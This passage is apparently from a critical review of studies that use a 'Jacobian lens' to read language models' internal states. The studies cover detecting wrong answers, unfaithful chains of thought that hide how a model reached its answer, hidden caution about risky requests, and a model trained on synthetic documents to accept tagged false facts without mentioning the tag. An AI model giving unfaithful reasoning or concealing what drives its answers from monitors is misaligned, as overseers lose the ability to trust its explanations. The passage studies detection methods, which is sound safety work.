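where v is the token's direction with length 1. The measure therefore combines the label margin with the size of the gradient along one direction. It also works when the output has levelled off, because it reruns the model rather than relying on the slope. The disadvantage is cost, since testing every step in both directions takes 100 extra runs for one answer.

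Komanduri and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On every dataset and in every model, right answers needed a larger average push than wrong ones. They also tested whether the push improved a classifier based on output entropy. Averaged over the three models, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Questions | Size of push | Output entropy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.828 |
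| PopQA (facts about often obscure entities) | 0.701 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.724 |
| MedQA (multiple-choice medical exams) | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.668 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.576 | 0.515 | 0.570 |

The push alone does worse than entropy on four of the five datasets. It adds 0.01 to 0.03 on three of them and helps most on TruthfulQA, where entropy is close to useless.

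TruthfulQA also illustrates the problem of confident errors. Changing a wrong answer there took an average push of 11 to 14 per cent, depending on the model. In each model, this was more than it took to change a right answer on SciQ (7 to 11 per cent). The test for whether an answer had changed differed between the two datasets, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a threshold chosen on science questions would probably classify many of the TruthfulQA misconceptions as reliable.

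MedQA comes closest to a small label set, because the model chooses from a short list of options. Adding the push there lowered the AUROC in all three models, whether the classifier started from entropy or from the probability of the top token. Adding it to a measure of agreement among ten sampled answers helped, but the combination was still worse than entropy alone. A possible reason is that the lens's most frequent token may be an answer letter. Pushing along that token's direction would then change the letter directly, and the size of the required push would mostly duplicate the information in the final margin.

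Komanduri and colleagues did not compare the lens's directions with those of the logit lens or with random ones, and they did not include a trained probe. The comparison with random directions matters most because, if a small push in any direction changes wrong answers more easily than right ones, the measure doesn't depend on the concepts the lens finds.

The evidence for hidden correct answers is mixed. On TriviaQA, the smallest push that changed a wrong answer made it right in 12 to 25 per cent of cases. That is hard to explain by chance because the questions are open-ended, and the lens had reportedly often shown the right answer already. On PopQA, the figure was only 3 to 6 per cent. On MedQA it was 19 to 52 per cent, but a random switch away from a wrong answer would be right a third of the time if there were four options.

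The researchers also trained the models on facts about some of the entities in PopQA to test whether better knowledge made answers more stable. In Llama, the average push rose from 4.2 to 6.0 per cent of the state's length for these entities and fell slightly for entities left out of the training. Gemma showed a similar but smaller difference. In Qwen, the push rose by 1.8 percentage points for the trained entities and by 1.6 for the others, so most of the increase did not come from the new facts.

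### Reasoning that hides how the model reached its answer

Many models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Researchers call it unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the Jacobian lens to detect such passages:

1. Collect faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same questions, and divide each chain into five stretches.
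2. At every layer and stretch, average the difference between the faithful and unfaithful states.
3. Find the tokens whose directions in the lens are closest to that difference.
4. In a new chain, measure how closely the states match these tokens and how the match changes across layers and stretches.
5. Train a logistic regression on these measurements to predict whether the chain is faithful.

They ran the detector on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares its AUROC with the best of four output-based measures and the better of two hidden-state probes on each dataset:

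| Dataset | Qwen3: output | Qwen3: probe | Qwen3: lens | Llama: output | Llama: probe | Llama: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.847 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.842 |
| AQuA | 0.736 | 0.788 | 0.840 | 0.694 | 0.748 | 0.758 |
| LogiQA | 0.735 | 0.594 | 0.744 | 0.635 | 0.616 | 0.645 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.647 | 0.795 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.577 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.482 | 0.622 | 0.627 |

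The lens detector beats the best output measure in all ten comparisons and the better probe in nine, though several leads are 0.01 or less. The setup gives the lens detector an advantage over the probes, because each probe used a single layer fixed in advance, while the lens detector had about 450 to 550 measurements from many layers. Wang and colleagues also report the combination of those measurements with the highest balanced accuracy.

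The lens detector is a trained probe that can use the states only through the directions of selected tokens. A probe with access to the same layers would be a fairer comparison. Replacing the detector's directions with logit-lens or random ones would show whether the Jacobian matters, but Wang and colleagues tested neither. When they moved detectors to a new dataset without retraining, the full lens detector stayed well ahead of the probe on the last token. It did not transfer much better, though, since the two kept 86 and 85 per cent of their original AUROC on average.

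Wang and colleagues had Qwen3 and Llama process finished chains, most of which other models had written. The states show how Qwen3 and Llama represent the text, not how the original model arrived at its answer. The detector is therefore closer to a text classifier than its description suggests.

Detecting unfaithful reasoning is also different from detecting wrong answers. Every question in BonaFide comes with a misleading hint, and the dataset keeps only chains whose answer follows the hint, so all 1,016 answers are wrong. A chain counts as faithful if it admits to relying on the hint. A high AUROC on this dataset is therefore not evidence that the method can detect errors, though the method may still help find explanations that one shouldn't trust.

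### Hidden caution about risky requests

Davide and Collovà tested Minerva with two small sets of words, which is close to a readout with two labels. One set signalled compliance with a request, and the other refusal or caution. They wrote 124 pairs of prompts in 12 categories of professional risk. Each pair had a risky request and a nearly identical safe one. For every prompt, they took the highest score in each set under the Jacobian lens, subtracted one from the other and averaged the difference over the middle layers. They then subtracted the safe prompt's average from the risky prompt's.

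The model behaved the same way on both prompts in 79 of the 124 pairs, so its output alone often gave no sign that it distinguished between them. The lens margin differed significantly between the prompts in two of the 12 categories after correction for multiple testing. Each category had only about ten pairs, so the model may still have distinguished between the prompts in the other ten categories. Even so, the margin was not a dependable sign of risk across topics, and the test did not measure whether it predicted bad answers.

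The same study found that a linear probe could identify true information at layer 10 with 77 per cent accuracy. Removing the probe's direction never restored a correct answer, but removing the lens's direction for the false answer often did. Davide and Collovà see this as an advantage of the lens, and it is one for correcting answers. A detector, however, only needs a signal that accompanies errors, whether or not that signal controls the output.

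### When no warning appears

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, studied a case in which the lens stopped showing a warning. To make a model treat any statement inside a special "facts" tag as true, they trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about roughly a thousand facts, mostly false. Each document followed a tag containing its fact. They then tested the model on false facts not in the training data.

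To see whether the model still registered these facts as false, they counted how many of the Jacobian lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, over layers 16 to 28 of 36:

| Model | Fact in the tag | Words of falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | False | 0.534 |
| Original model | True | 0.007 |
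| Model trained on one false fact | That same fact | 0.006 |
| Model trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Model trained to trust the tag | False | 0.013 |
| Model trained to trust the tag | True | 0.010 |

The lens separates false facts from true ones well in the original model, but the difference almost disappears after training. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the trained model does not seem to flag the false facts as false internally.

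Training could have changed the model's internal format so that the old lens no longer worked, but new lenses fitted on the trained models gave nearly the same result. The lens also still found some words of falsity when the prompt contained false statements without the tag. It found an average of 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained models, compared with 1.74 in the original. With the tag, the average was at most 0.01. Because the lens could still detect such words in the trained models, their absence inside the tag is more meaningful.

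The model may still represent the statements as false in a way that doesn't promote these particular words. The researchers had removed hedging and any mention of the true facts from the training documents, so the model may have learned to avoid words that express doubt without changing how it represents the facts. The drop outside the tag fits this explanation. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could test it, but the study included neither such a probe nor a logit-lens version of the word count.

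The behavioural evidence also gives the lens limited support. When a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong, the original model held on to it in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the trained model, which had fewer words of falsity, did so in 47 per cent. But within the trained model, the count of these words did not predict which facts it would defend (AUROC 0.47). The AUROC rose to 0.79 after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without strengthening its belief in the facts.

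Even if the lens measures belief correctly here, it cannot distinguish a false belief from a true one. In the model trained on a single false fact, the count for that fact was 0.006, close to the 0.007 for true facts in the original model. An error detector based on these words would have marked both as reliable.
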